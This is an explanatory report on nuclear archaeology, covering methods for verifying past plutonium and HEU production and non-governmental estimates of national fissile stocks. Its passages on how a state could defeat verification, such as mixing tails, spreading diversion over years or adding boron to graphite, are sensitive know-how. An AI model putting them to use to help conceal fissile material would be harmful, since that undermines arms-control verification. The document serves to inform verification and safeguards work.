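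Inspectors also need to know how long each load of fuel stayed in the reactor, since fuel that stays in longer yields less plutonium for the same number of neutrons. They measure this exposure by the energy each tonne of fuel produced. According to Wood and colleagues, an error of 100 megawatt-days per tonne changes the plutonium estimate by about 2.2 percent. Some of the Russian records that would help have been lost or destroyed.

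Even a perfect estimate of how much plutonium a reactor produced would not give the size of the stock, because reprocessing does not recover all of it. Wood and colleagues put the share recovered at 95 to 99 percent, and the exact figure is hard to establish years later.

Sampling also requires the owner's permission and can be expensive. The Trawsfynydd samples cost about $146,000. PNNL expected to pay nearly $1 million to sample one closed reactor at Hanford, where workers would have needed more radiation protection and would have had to remove metal linings from the channels.

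The core also has to be intact. Dismantling it does not change the isotopes, but once workers have mixed up the blocks, inspectors no longer know where each sample came from and cannot easily reconstruct the pattern of fluence. If the core is gone, inspectors may have to turn to the waste from reprocessing, the approach in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*. PNNL had less success with Hanford's waste in the 1990s, finding only a weak relationship between the waste and total production.

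### What makes graphite good evidence

Graphite has four properties that make it useful for this purpose:

- The changes accumulate. Inspectors can arrive decades after production and still measure the total. By contrast, Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, describe a detector that could monitor a reactor from outside the building by picking up the antineutrinos it emits, but it would have to be there while the reactor was running.
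- Operators cannot easily reset it. Only neutrons can change the isotopes already in the graphite, but adding fresh impurities can disguise the change. In the Yongbyon example, adding natural boron equal to just 5 percent of what was left would reduce the estimated fluence by about 31 percent. Cooling water that leaked into several Russian reactors may have had a similar effect by accident. Anyone doing this deliberately would have to adjust several elements consistently, throughout the core.
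- Operators do not normally replace it. Reid and colleagues knew of no large production reactor in the United States, Britain, France or Russia where operators had replaced a significant part of the graphite. Russian reactors did have replaceable graphite sleeves in their fuel channels, but these are only about a centimetre thick, so inspectors can take samples from the original blocks behind them.
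- Known physics connects it to plutonium production. The neutrons that alter the impurities come from the same fissions that make the plutonium, and physicists can measure the cross sections independently. Inspectors can therefore calculate production without first calibrating the method on a reactor whose output they already know.

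## Can past uranium enrichment be reconstructed?

Inspectors have no equivalent of the graphite method for uranium. Calculations suggest that they could tell whether a plant had made reactor fuel or HEU, and roughly how much, if the plant was small and simple and its owner kept all the tails. For a large programme like the American one, they could at best check whether the surviving evidence fits the declaration. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Science & Global Security, 2014) quotes scientists at PNNL, where the graphite method was developed, who call the problem "far less experimentally mature" than its plutonium counterpart. Most of the proposed methods still need validation, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*.

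Past enrichment is hard to reconstruct partly because the same plant can make very different products. Inspectors can count a plant's stages to learn whether it could have made HEU. But Fetter points out that operators could switch a plant between producing a little HEU and a lot of reactor fuel, and inspectors might not notice. Enrichment equipment also retains less evidence than a reactor, because separating molecules doesn't expose it to the intense neutron radiation that a reactor's graphite receives. The uranium gas does leave dust, corrosion and faint radiation damage, but nobody has yet turned any of these into an established measure of a plant's total output.

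### What the weight of the tails can show

The tails are the obvious place to start, since operators have usually just stored them in steel tanks. All the uranium that enters a plant must come out as product or tails, and so must all the uranium-235. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and x is the percentage of uranium-235 in each, then

F = P + T

x_F × F = x_P × P + x_T × T

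Combining the two equations gives the mass of product:

P = T × (x_F − x_T) / (x_P − x_F)

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight. For 1,000 kilograms of tails containing 0.2 percent, the two possible products are

93 percent HEU: 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.2) / (93 − 0.711) ≈ 5.5 kg

3 percent reactor fuel: 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.2) / (3 − 0.711) ≈ 220 kg

The tails weigh the same and contain the same share of uranium-235 in both cases, so inspectors need other information to tell the cases apart.

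Plant records can help show whether a plant made the HEU or the fuel. Making the HEU takes about 1,300 SWU, and making the fuel takes about 960. If a government made the HEU but claimed to have made fuel, the plant's electricity records would still indicate 1,300 SWU, enough for about 300 kilograms of fuel. That much fuel would need some 1,660 kilograms of natural uranium, but the plant received only 1,006. A forger could reconcile the electricity use with the uranium deliveries by claiming that the plant had extracted more of the uranium-235, leaving just under 0.1 percent in the tails, but a sample of the tails would disprove that claim.

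The check works only if inspectors know how much enrichment work the plant did. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, suggests estimating this from electricity use and the number of machines running over time. Sharp doubts that anyone could derive a plant's capacity to within 10 percent from evidence that can't be faked, but thinks inspectors might confirm that such an estimate fits all the surviving records.

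How fast tails accumulate is another clue. A plant that does 15,000 SWU a year and leaves 0.2 percent in the tails produces about 14.8 tonnes of tails a year when it makes 4 percent fuel, but only 11.5 tonnes when it makes 93 percent HEU. In Sharp's simulations, inspectors could distinguish the two even with a 10 percent uncertainty in the plant's capacity, but adding a 10 percent error in the mass of tails made the results overlap. To catch 95 percent of HEU production while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of fuel production, inspectors would need to know the yearly mass of tails to within about 5 percent.

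A government can't defeat this test by hiding tails, because a smaller pile looks more like HEU production. But for the same reason, an honest government could look guilty if it had sold some of its tails or used them for something else.

### The uranium-234 signature

Fetter's proposal uses a third isotope, uranium-234, which makes up about 55 of every million atoms in natural uranium. Engineers try to design a plant so that streams of gas have the same share of uranium-235 wherever they meet, because mixing unequal streams undoes some of the separation. If uranium had only two isotopes, matching one would also match the other, and the tails would be identical whatever the plant produced.

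Uranium-234 prevents a perfect match. It is lighter than uranium-235, so each stage separates it from uranium-238 about a third more strongly. Uranium-234 therefore concentrates faster than uranium-235 in the enriching stages, which leaves less of it in the gas flowing back towards the tails. The more enriching stages there are, the less uranium-234 ends up in the tails. Fetter calculated how much remains in tails with 0.2 percent uranium-235.

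| Uranium-235 in the product (percent) | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million by weight) | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.19 | 278 |
| 4 | 7.02 | 285 |
| 20 | 6.52 | 307 |
| 90 | 6.405 | 312 |

The ratio is 10 to 12 percent higher for weapon-grade HEU than for reactor fuel. With 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails, the difference shrinks to 8 or 9 percent. The ratio hardly changes above 20 percent enrichment, so the test is much better at telling HEU from fuel than at telling grades of HEU apart.

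Laboratories can easily measure a difference of this size. According to Sharp, mass spectrometers can measure such isotope concentrations to within 0.01 to 0.1 percent. If inspectors knew exactly what uranium had gone into the plant and measured the tails to 0.1 percent, they could calculate the mass of product per tonne of tails with an error of about 1 percent for fuel enriched to 4 percent and 13 percent for HEU enriched to 90 percent.

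It is harder to know how much uranium-234 the feed contained. This isotope forms when uranium-238 decays through thorium and protactinium, and water can carry those elements out of the ore before the decay is complete. The uranium-234 content therefore varies slightly between mines. The international reference range is 50 to 59 atoms per million, which is a wider spread than the signature. A later study of ore from many mines found a range of only 51 to 54.

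Sharp tested how much this matters by simulating 5,000 sets of tails from plants making either 4 percent fuel or 93 percent HEU. The simulated inspector did not know the feed's uranium-234 content and assumed the middle of the range. With the narrow range, the inspector identified every case correctly. With the wide range, he or she mistook fuel for HEU in nearly a quarter of the possible cases and HEU for fuel in about as many. Samples of the ore, of unused feed or of the product could narrow the range. This is easiest if the plant used ore from a single mine, but South Africa had more than 20 mines.

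In a large programme, a plant may draw off reactor fuel and HEU at the same time, and the uranium-234 in its tails then falls between the two values. Inspectors could check whether the tails fit the declared history, but other histories might fit equally well. American plants also enriched uranium that had already been through a reactor. Such uranium contains less uranium-235 and some uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron. Fetter's calculation can allow for this only if inspectors know what the feed contained.

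Five samples from American enrichment plants show that such traces can reveal where some of the feed came from but miss past HEU production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that analysts found uranium-236, which proved that some of the feed had been in a reactor, and traces of weapon-grade plutonium, which they inferred came from a reactor fuelled with natural uranium. But they found no HEU, although three samples came from Portsmouth, which had made uranium enriched to as much as 97 percent until a few years earlier.

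### Dating the tails

Inspectors could also work out when a plant produced its tails. Fresh tails contain almost none of uranium's decay products, which then build up at a known rate. Uranium-234 turns into thorium-230, and uranium-235 turns into protactinium-231. Over a few decades, the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 is very nearly

ratio = age × ln 2 / half-life

Uranium-234 decays to thorium-230 with a half-life of 245,400 years, so after 20 years the tails contain about 56 atoms of thorium-230 for every million of uranium-234 (20 × 0.693 / 245,400). Measuring this ratio to 0.1 percent would date 20-year-old tails to within about a week.

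This date is an average for the whole tank, which a small plant may take months to fill. If the plant filled two tanks in succession at the same rate, it switched tanks midway between their average dates. Taking the sample may be the hardest part, because it has to contain uranium and its decay products in the same proportions as the tank. Sharp assumes that inspectors can do this, but acknowledges that someone still has to develop the technique.

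Dates make cheating harder because the false records must fit the physical evidence year by year. Sharp considers a government that has a plant like South Africa's, which ran for about ten years, and hides 55 kilograms of HEU, roughly a year's output.

| What the government does | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Leaves the tails in place and omits the HEU from its declaration | The uranium-234 in the tails |
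| Hides the tails and claims that the plant stood idle | A year missing from the dated tails; electricity and uranium records; interviews with staff |
| Hides the tails and claims that the plant made reactor fuel | Several tonnes of fuel that it cannot produce; too little natural uranium in the records |
| Claims that the HEU was only 45 percent enriched, for a research reactor | About 100 kilograms of HEU that it cannot produce |
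| Takes a seventh of the HEU and tails in each of seven years | Partly empty tanks; an unexplained drop in the plant's capacity |
| Mixes in tails left from making 1 percent enriched uranium | Dates that do not fit; half as much tails again |

The mixing trick would defeat the uranium-234 test if that test were used alone. By Fetter's figures, a mixture of two parts tails from HEU production and one part tails from enriching uranium to 1 percent would contain about 7.0 parts per million of uranium-234, the same as tails from producing 4 percent fuel.

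Sharp thinks spreading the theft over several years may be the hardest scheme to detect. If inspectors knew the plant's capacity to within 10 percent, the government could hide only about 5 kilograms a year. Over seven years that would total 35 kilograms, well short of 55 kilograms but still more than the IAEA assumes a first bomb requires.

All these results come from calculations for idealised plants. Inspectors in South Africa used measurements of real tails, but mainly to establish how much uranium-235 the tails contained.

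### How the tails are disappearing

Researchers disagree about how easily a government could hide its tails. Fetter considers it a large task, and suggests that aerial radiation surveys might find a big hidden stockpile. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* calls hiding waste containers "trivially easy". The answer depends on the amount. By the balance above, HEU for one bomb leaves about 5 tonnes of tails, which would half fill a standard American storage tank. The United States made about 850 tonnes of HEU, not counting material that it fed back into the plants, and a tenth of that would leave about 15,000 tonnes. (Fetter gives 100,000 tonnes, which does not fit the balance.)

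Governments have also been destroying this evidence for ordinary commercial and environmental reasons. Old tails still contain some uranium-235, so operators have fed them back into enrichment plants to extract more of it. According to Sharp, American operators did this with more than half of the relevant tails at Paducah and with large amounts from the other two diffusion plants, often after mixing tails from different sources. Russia has probably re-enriched a larger share, since it made more HEU than the United States but had a similar quantity of tails left.

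Up to 10 percent of the American tails may have gone into armour-piercing ammunition, for which demand approached 2,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. In 2008 the United States finished building two plants to convert the remaining half a million tonnes into a more stable oxide. Conversion does not change the uranium isotopes, but the chemical processing will probably make the tails very hard to date. Sharp expected that useful measurements of the American tails would become almost impossible within about 20 years. At the time, Russia had no plans to convert its own tails.

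A government could preserve much of the information by measuring each tank before it re-enriches or converts the contents. Sharp also recommends sealing tanks, storing tails from different periods separately, and recording the isotopes in the feed, the number of machines running and the electricity they use.

### Deposits in diffusion plants

If the tails are gone, inspectors could examine the plant itself. Gaseous diffusion plants, which made more than half of the world's HEU, are the most promising because so much uranium builds up inside them. When moist air leaks in, the uranium gas reacts with the water and forms tiny solid particles. The porous barriers that separate the isotopes also trap these particles.

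Philippe and Glaser (2014), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants*, studied how inspectors might use these particles, with the French plant at Pierrelatte as their example. The plant's barriers were small tubes, and the first of its four units held more than five million of them. The enrichment of the uranium on a tube would show roughly where in the plant the tube had been, and the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 would give the average age of the deposit. If a laboratory could date particles one by one, it might identify when the plant was running and when it was shut.

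Inspectors would estimate total output by multiplying the running time by the production rate, which has to come from a model of the plant. Philippe and Glaser used published figures for the last of Pierrelatte's four units, including its 1,150 stages and the amount of gas flowing through them. They calculated that it could make about 580 kilograms of weapon-grade HEU a year. Some of its compressors had run for over 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, which gives 14 tonnes, plus or minus 2. Earlier estimates had been around 35 tonnes.

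Philippe and Glaser had no particles to analyse, so this sharp reduction is not a test of the particle method. It also depends on the assumption that France took no additional HEU from the third unit, which enriched uranium to 25 percent.

Philippe and Glaser could compare their model with real deposits in only one case, and its prediction was far too low. The model predicted that each tube in the first unit would collect 0.13 milligrams of the particles a year. Tubes that the operators had replaced and buried after about two and a half years had collected 40 to 80 milligrams a year, at least 300 times as much. Philippe and Glaser conclude that the plant was not working as designed in those years. Inspectors therefore can't infer how much uranium a plant processed from the weight of its deposits, because the weight depends heavily on how much air leaked in. The deposits' isotopes and ages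 would still be informative, but only for the period since the operators last replaced the tubes.

Dismantling destroys much of this evidence too. At Pierrelatte, workers ground up the tubes, mixed them together and sealed them in concrete. At Capenhurst in Britain, 99 percent of the plant's 160,000 tonnes of metal and concrete went for recycling. Philippe and Glaser suggest compressors as another source of evidence. Each compressor in Pierrelatte's first unit still held about 900 grams of a solid uranium compound after cleaning.

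### Corrosion in pipes and tanks

Centrifuge plants are cleaner, but the uranium gas still corrodes their metal parts. PNNL has proposed measuring the thickness of this corrosion and the uranium isotopes and decay products in it, according to Science & Global Security. In principle, these measurements could show how much gas the plant enriched, to what level and in how many campaigns, and how long ago the last campaign ended.

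Tests have so far achieved much less. In *Secondary ion mass spectrometry signatures for verifying declarations of fissile-material production*, Willingham, Naes and colleagues (2015) examined a corroded piece of pipe from an enrichment facility, the first reported direct analysis of this kind. They used a beam of ions to wear away the corrosion and measured the isotopes that came off. The uranium was about 1.15 percent uranium-235, with an error of about a sixth of that value. This identified it as slightly enriched but did not show how much gas had passed through the pipe. The composition was the same to a depth of 23.5 micrometres, so this piece showed no sign of successive campaigns.

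In *A Proof of Principle Nuclear Forensics Technique for Determining 235U Enrichment*, Collins, Fitzpatrick and colleagues looked for chemical changes and radiation damage in steel storage cylinders. They found some signs of uranium-235 and considered the technique promising. But the cylinders had held only natural uranium, so the test could not show whether the method can distinguish between fuel and HEU.

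### Radiation damage in seals

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have proposed using the plant's seals, which are often made of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. Uranium gives off alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules. The shorter pieces crystallise more readily, so a damaged sample releases more heat when it solidifies after being melted. The damage is permanent, and most of it comes from uranium-234, which accounts for 85 percent of the alpha particles from fuel enriched to 4 percent and 97 percent of those from weapon-grade uranium.

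To test the idea, the MIT team cut discs 4.4 millimetres wide from commercial PTFE film. They divided 48 of the discs into four groups and used an accelerator to fire a different dose of helium ions, which are the same as alpha particles, at each group. Another 20 discs received none. The team then melted all the discs and measured the heat they released as they solidified.

To relate the doses to enrichment, the team modelled a pipe five centimetres wide that carried uranium gas for a year. Combining the model with the measurements gave these values:

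| Uranium in the pipe for one year | Heat released (joules per gram) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| 5 percent enriched | 20.5 |
| 20 percent enriched | 22.9 |
| 90 percent enriched | 27.3 |

The differences are statistically clear, and the MIT team puts the detection limit at less than one weapon's worth of HEU. That limit depends on the assumed pipe width, gas pressure and uranium-234 content. Simple theory predicted that 93 percent HEU would contain 5 or 6 percent uranium-234, but published measurements show about 1 percent, so the team adjusted its model to match the measurements.

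A single seal also would not show whether the plant had made HEU or reactor fuel, because a large amount of reactor fuel can do the same damage as a small amount of HEU. The plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5 percent fuel as 90 percent HEU to match the damage, and its owner might struggle to explain where the fuel had gone. A second seal from elsewhere in the plant could show which it had made, since each part of the plant handles uranium of a different enrichment. The team calculates that inspectors would need one more seal than the number of production campaigns they want to distinguish.

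PTFE varies from one piece to the next, even within the same sheet, and inspectors would rarely have an unused seal from the same batch for comparison. The team's solution is to cut a seal into slices about a micrometre thick and use the deeper ones, which alpha particles can't reach, as the undamaged comparison. In tests on five irradiated pieces, the damage faded at about the expected depth. The pattern of damage could also help expose a forgery, because simulations suggest that uranium gas damages the plastic differently from an accelerator beam.

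By 2021 the team had tested the method only using new plastic and an accelerator beam, not on seals from a working plant. Even if it works on those seals, they are much easier to replace than a reactor's graphite, and a new seal will show only what happened after it was installed.

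## How are stocks estimated for states that have never published them?

Russia, China, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never published their military stocks. Measuring graphite, tails or old pipes requires the owner's consent, so analysts estimate these stocks from memoirs, official histories, leaked documents and satellite images. Apart from plutonium figures that North Korea has given to inspectors and to the United States, these states have made no declarations to test the estimates against, so nobody outside their governments knows how accurate the estimates are. Later declarations showed that early outside estimates were wrong by up to 24 percent for American plutonium and by 50 to 67 percent for British HEU.

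*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), puts the world total at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, excluding material already used in reactors. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. The seven states hold about 60 percent of all the HEU and 70 percent of the weapons plutonium. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* warns that such non-governmental estimates often have large uncertainties.

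The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) prints essentially the same figures in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Members of the panel wrote the appendix, so the agreement between the two sources does not confirm either.

### Reactor histories and memoirs: Soviet plutonium

The Soviet Union built 12 graphite reactors to make plutonium according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, or 13 according to Wood and colleagues. Since the cold war, memoirs and historical documents have revealed when most of them started, how powerful they were and how often they broke down.

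Analysts can use a reactor's power to estimate how much plutonium it made. Each of the later reactors at Seversk in Siberia, for example, ran at 1,900 megawatts after upgrades, so it produced 79,800 megawatt-days of heat in 42 days at full power. The panel calculates that the fuel then held about 69 kilograms of plutonium, or 0.86 grams per megawatt-day. At that rate, the panel's figure of 500 kilograms a year per reactor corresponds to about 300 days at full power.

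The designers had intended these reactors to run at 1,450 megawatts, which would have given only about 380 kilograms. Relying on the design power would have caused a much larger error for older reactors. Three at the Mayak site in the Urals were designed for 300 megawatts and about 100 kilograms a year, but engineers eventually ran them at 1,200 megawatts and made 270 kilograms. They did this by pumping more water through the core, using alloys that resisted corrosion and cooling the graphite with nitrogen instead of air. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific leader, proposed running the first reactor harder in winter, when the cooling water was colder.

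Adding up the reactors' output year by year gives 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, plus or minus 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power levels. The panel allows 6 tonnes for a 5 percent error in the upgraded power and 5 tonnes for not knowing how quickly operators reached it. About 150 accidents in which fuel melted add less than a tonne of uncertainty, because repairs usually took only days.

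The panel combines these errors as if they were independent. If the sources overstate both the final power and the speed of the upgrades, the two main errors add up to 11 tonnes.

The panel subtracts 17 tonnes from production to estimate today's stock. This includes 5.5 tonnes lost in reprocessing, 3.9 tonnes used in tests, at an assumed 4 kilograms per device, and 0.1 tonnes in warheads that sank with three submarines. The panel bases the largest item, 7 tonnes lost while making weapon parts, on American experience, where the loss was about 5 percent. If Soviet workers lost half as much, the stock would be 3.5 tonnes larger. The panel nevertheless keeps the margin at 8 tonnes.

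That leaves 128 tonnes, of which Russia had promised not to use 40 in weapons. The current estimate is still the remaining 88 tonnes. But in October 2025 Russia formally left one of the agreements behind those promises, and according to Kristensen and Korda's appendix, the status of 25 tonnes is now uncertain.

### Krypton-85 in the air

Reactor histories come largely from people who worked in the programme. Krypton-85, a radioactive gas, provides independent evidence. It forms when uranium splits and stays mostly inside the fuel until a plant reprocesses the fuel. The gas does not react chemically, so it escapes into the atmosphere and spreads around the world unless the plant traps it.

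Analysts measure the concentration of krypton-85 in air samples and scale it up to the whole atmosphere. They then correct for radioactive decay and subtract the releases from plants whose output they know. The remainder must come from the other plants, and analysts use reactor physics to calculate the corresponding amount of plutonium. The 1997 book by Albright and colleagues, published for SIPRI, includes an estimate of Soviet military plutonium through 1983 based on krypton releases and another based on the reactors.

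Estimating military plutonium from krypton-85 requires subtracting the gas released by civil reprocessing plants, and errors in that subtraction are the method's main weakness. *Update and improvement of the global krypton-85 emission inventory* finds that reprocessing plants are by far the largest source of the gas and estimates that the atmosphere held about 5,500 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) at the end of 2009. About three of every thousand fissions produce krypton-85, so separating a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium releases roughly 17 petabecquerels, or 0.3 percent of that total. An error of a few percent in French or British civil releases could therefore hide several tonnes of military plutonium.

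The evidence also fades, because half of the krypton decays in just under 11 years. By 2009, only about 3 percent of the gas released in 1955 was left. Unlike a graphite block, the atmosphere has to be sampled around the time of the release.

### Plant histories: Soviet HEU

Soviet HEU is harder to estimate because four large plants changed their equipment repeatedly and also made fuel for power stations. Published histories often describe growth in relative terms, and the panel turned these descriptions into a running total.

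The first plant, at Novouralsk in the Urals, initially made 0.178 kilograms of 75 percent enriched uranium a day, which takes about 10,000 SWU a year. According to one history, the site's output by the end of 1957 was 100 times that of the first plant in 1950. The panel used this and other data on the machines to estimate a capacity of 900,000 SWU a year. Upgrades reportedly doubled that by 1962, and centrifuges then added about 40 percent. An error in an early figure can carry through to the later ones.

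The panel puts the total enrichment work of all four plants through 1987 at 400 million SWU. It subtracts 107 million for power-station fuel, 28.5 million for naval reactors and 0.5 million for research reactors. The remaining 264 million would make about 1,250 tonnes of 90 percent HEU, plus or minus 120. The main source of error is the total enrichment work, where a margin of about 22 million SWU corresponds to 110 tonnes of HEU. Uncertainty about how much uranium-235 the plants left in the tails contributes an error of 40 tonnes, which the panel again treats as independent.

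A 1993 remark by Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, offers a rough check on the panel's estimate. He said that the 500 tonnes of HEU Russia was selling were "somewhere around 40 percent" of its reserves, which implies reserves of 1,250 tonnes. The panel estimates that 1,250 tonnes had been produced and about 90 of them used, which would leave about 1,160. Adding those 90 tonnes to Mikhailov's figure implies production of about 1,340 tonnes, which is still within the panel's margin. But his percentage was loose, and a true share between 36 and 44 percent would put reserves between 1,140 and 1,390 tonnes.

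### Newly released information: China

American intelligence had trouble estimating China's HEU production even with photographs of the plant. U-2 spy planes photographed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou in 1959 and 1963. Analysts judged that the building could hold about 1,800 stages, fewer than the 4,000 needed to produce weapon-grade uranium. The government expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. When China tested that bomb in October 1964, the debris showed that it had used HEU.

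The panel's 2010 estimate for Lanzhou combines Chinese media reports of growing capacity with evidence that the plant stopped making HEU in 1980, not 1987 as analysts had generally assumed. This gives 1.1 million SWU, enough for about 6 tonnes of HEU.

Another 14 tonnes come from a second plant, at Heping, about which much less is known. Satellite images show a building slightly larger than Lanzhou's. The panel assumes that the plant started with about 90,000 SWU a year, similar to Lanzhou in 1975, because China built it as a backup and had no reason to make it much bigger. Heping accounts for 70 percent of China's estimated production of 20 tonnes, and that share depends largely on this assumption. If the plant had half the assumed capacity, the total would fall by 7 tonnes, which is more than the stated margin of 4 tonnes.

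After subtracting reactor fuel, tests and losses, the panel estimated the stock at 16 tonnes, plus or minus 4. Earlier estimates of production had ranged from 17 to 26 tonnes.

The plutonium estimate fell much further. China made its plutonium in two reactors, at Jiuquan from 1966 to 1984 and at Guangyuan from 1973 to about 1990. In 2010, information emerged about an underground site at Fuling, where China had planned three 80-megawatt reactors as a backup for Jiuquan. The panel inferred that the Jiuquan reactor had been designed for about the same total power, 250 megawatts, and that the Guangyuan reactor was a copy of it.

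A 250-megawatt reactor that makes 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day would produce 82 kilograms a year if it ran continuously at full power. Over 35 reactor-years, that is 2.9 tonnes. The panel estimated 2 tonnes, plus or minus 0.5, which corresponds to running at about 70 percent of full power on average. Earlier estimates ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes.

The current estimate of China's plutonium stock is 2.9 tonnes, plus or minus 0.6, up from the 2010 estimate of 1.8 tonnes. Adding the 0.2 tonnes that the panel thinks China used in tests gives total production of 3.1 tonnes. The two reactors could not have made that much at 250 megawatts, even if they had never shut down, so the newer estimate implies that they ran at higher power. The Fuling plans may have been a good guide to the original design, but, as in the Soviet Union, the design power did not determine the power at which the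 reactors ran.

### An insider's testimony: Israel

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona from 1976 to 1985, later disclosed a lot about its plutonium production. Satellite images could add less about Dimona than about other sites because a 1997 American law discouraged companies from releasing detailed pictures of Israel.

Analysts can use testimony about a separation plant to estimate the power of the reactor that supplied it. A plant that separated 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, for example, would need fuel that had produced about 44,000 megawatt-days of heat. A reactor running at about 150 megawatts would produce that much in 300 days.

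The main uncertainty in the panel's 2010 estimate of 800 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 150, is the power of the Dimona reactor. Its design power was 24 megawatts, but operators may have raised it to 40, then to 70, and possibly to 150 for a period in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Each year at 150 megawatts instead of 70 would add about 22 kilograms, so eight such years would add more than 170 kilograms, which is larger than the panel's margin.

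The newest estimate of Israel's plutonium stock is 870 kilograms, plus or minus 100. It assumes that Israel used the reactor partly to make tritium from 1997. If it did not, the stock could be as high as 1,150 kilograms, which exceeds the central estimate by nearly three times the stated margin. A technician who left in 1985 could not have seen whether the reactor's use changed in 1997.

### Reactor operation and burnup: India

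The power of India's two weapons reactors is well known, but how steadily they ran is not. The 40-megawatt CIRUS reactor, near Mumbai, operated from 1963 until 2010. The 100-megawatt Dhruva reactor, next to it, started in 1985. If both had run at full power without a break, they would have made about 1.4 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 2010.

The panel estimated a stock of 0.5 tonnes, plus or minus 0.15, with about 0.09 tonnes used in tests and in an experimental reactor. This implies that the reactors produced only about 40 percent of their maximum. An error of ten percentage points in that share would change the total by 0.14 tonnes, almost the entire margin of error. The estimate was slightly lower than previous ones mainly because the panel had lowered its estimate of this share.

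India also has plutonium from power reactors that the IAEA does not inspect. Analysts estimate it using burnup, the heat that each tonne of fuel produces before operators remove it. They calculate a station's heat output from the electricity it generates, then divide it by the burnup to get the tonnes of spent fuel. Burnup also determines how much plutonium each tonne contains, and multiplying that by the tonnes of spent fuel gives the total plutonium in it. The panel put this total at about 9 tonnes in 2010.

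How much plutonium India has separated for breeder reactors depends on how well its reprocessing plants have worked. The panel's estimate was 3.5 tonnes in 2010, plus or minus 0.5, and the newest is 11 tonnes, plus or minus 6. Because of that intended use, the panel does not count this plutonium as available for weapons, although it could in principle be used in them. Including it would change the total available for weapons far more than any error in the estimate for CIRUS and Dhruva.

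### Centrifuges and uranium supply: Pakistan

The main unknown in estimating Pakistan's HEU stock is the number and capacity of its centrifuge plants. The SIPRI appendix lists the Kahuta plant's capacity as 30,000 to 45,000 SWU a year. At about 200 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for 150 to 225 kilograms of weapon-grade HEU a year. A second plant, at Gadwal, is operating, but the appendix gives no capacity for it.

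Pakistan's estimated stock of highly enriched uranium rose from 2.6 ± 1 tonnes in 2010 to 5.5 ± 1.6 tonnes in 2025, an average of about 200 kilograms a year. That rate is within the range estimated for the Kahuta plant alone. Pakistan could have made more if the Gadwal plant added substantially to its total capacity.

Uranium supply can set an upper limit on how much HEU and plutonium a state has produced. Each kilogram of 90 percent HEU requires about 220 kilograms of natural uranium if the tails contain 0.3 percent uranium-235, so producing 200 kilograms a year would take about 44 tonnes. Pakistan's four plutonium reactors at Khushab would together need about another 44 tonnes a year if each runs at 45 megawatts for two-thirds of the time and each tonne of fuel produces 1,000 megawatt-days. An analyst who knew the output of Pakistan's mines could check whether it was enough for both. Production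 could have exceeded this limit if Pakistan stockpiled uranium, imported it secretly or re-enriched uranium recovered from spent fuel.

The panel estimated in 2010 that the first Khushab reactor had made between 60 and 130 kilograms of plutonium. It assumed a power of 40 to 50 megawatts and output between 50 and 80 percent of the maximum. These two ranges alone create a twofold difference between the low and high estimates. The current estimate is 620 kilograms, plus or minus 210, if Pakistan is separating the plutonium from all four reactors.

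### Satellite images: North Korea

Analysts can often tell from satellite images whether North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon is running. They look for steam, warm water entering the river and vehicles near the fuel buildings. But steam does not reveal the reactor's exact power, and clouds or gaps between images can hide a shutdown. If analysts mistake 60 idle days for full operation at 25 megawatts, they overestimate plutonium production by 1.5 kilograms.

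Analysts also need to know when operators removed the fuel and reprocessed it. North Korea reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium in June 2008. The SIPRI appendix adds plutonium from three later fuel unloadings, in 2009, 2016 and 2018, and subtracts the plutonium used in six nuclear tests. The result is about 40 kilograms, with no margin of error given. That is enough for five bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each.

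Images are much less useful for HEU, because centrifuges fit inside ordinary buildings. In November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a plant at Yongbyon with up to 2,000 centrifuges. It had installed them since early 2009 in an existing building.

The SIPRI appendix estimates this plant's capacity at 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, which could make 40 to 80 kilograms of weapon-grade HEU annually, or 600 to 1,200 kilograms over 15 years. Independent estimates of the stock range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. The low end is plausible if the plant spent much of its time making reactor fuel, but the high end probably requires at least one more plant. Analysts believe another exists. In June 2026, IPFM published a post about a new enrichment facility in the country.

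### A trade union's figures: France

Part of the French plutonium estimate relies on data from a trade union, which in 1980 published the annual fuel use and burnup of three military reactors at Marcoule. Multiplying the amount of fuel by its burnup gives the heat output, from which the panel calculated that the reactors had made about 4 tonnes of plutonium over their lifetimes. However, the union's data imply that two of the reactors ran 20 to 40 percent above the power reported elsewhere.

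Other reactors at Marcoule bring the total to 4.6 tonnes, and power stations may have added up to 1.7 tonnes. The largest uncertainty is how much France used power stations for weapons. The panel adopted 7 tonnes for total production, somewhat more than the sum of its figures, and subtracted about 1 tonne for tests.

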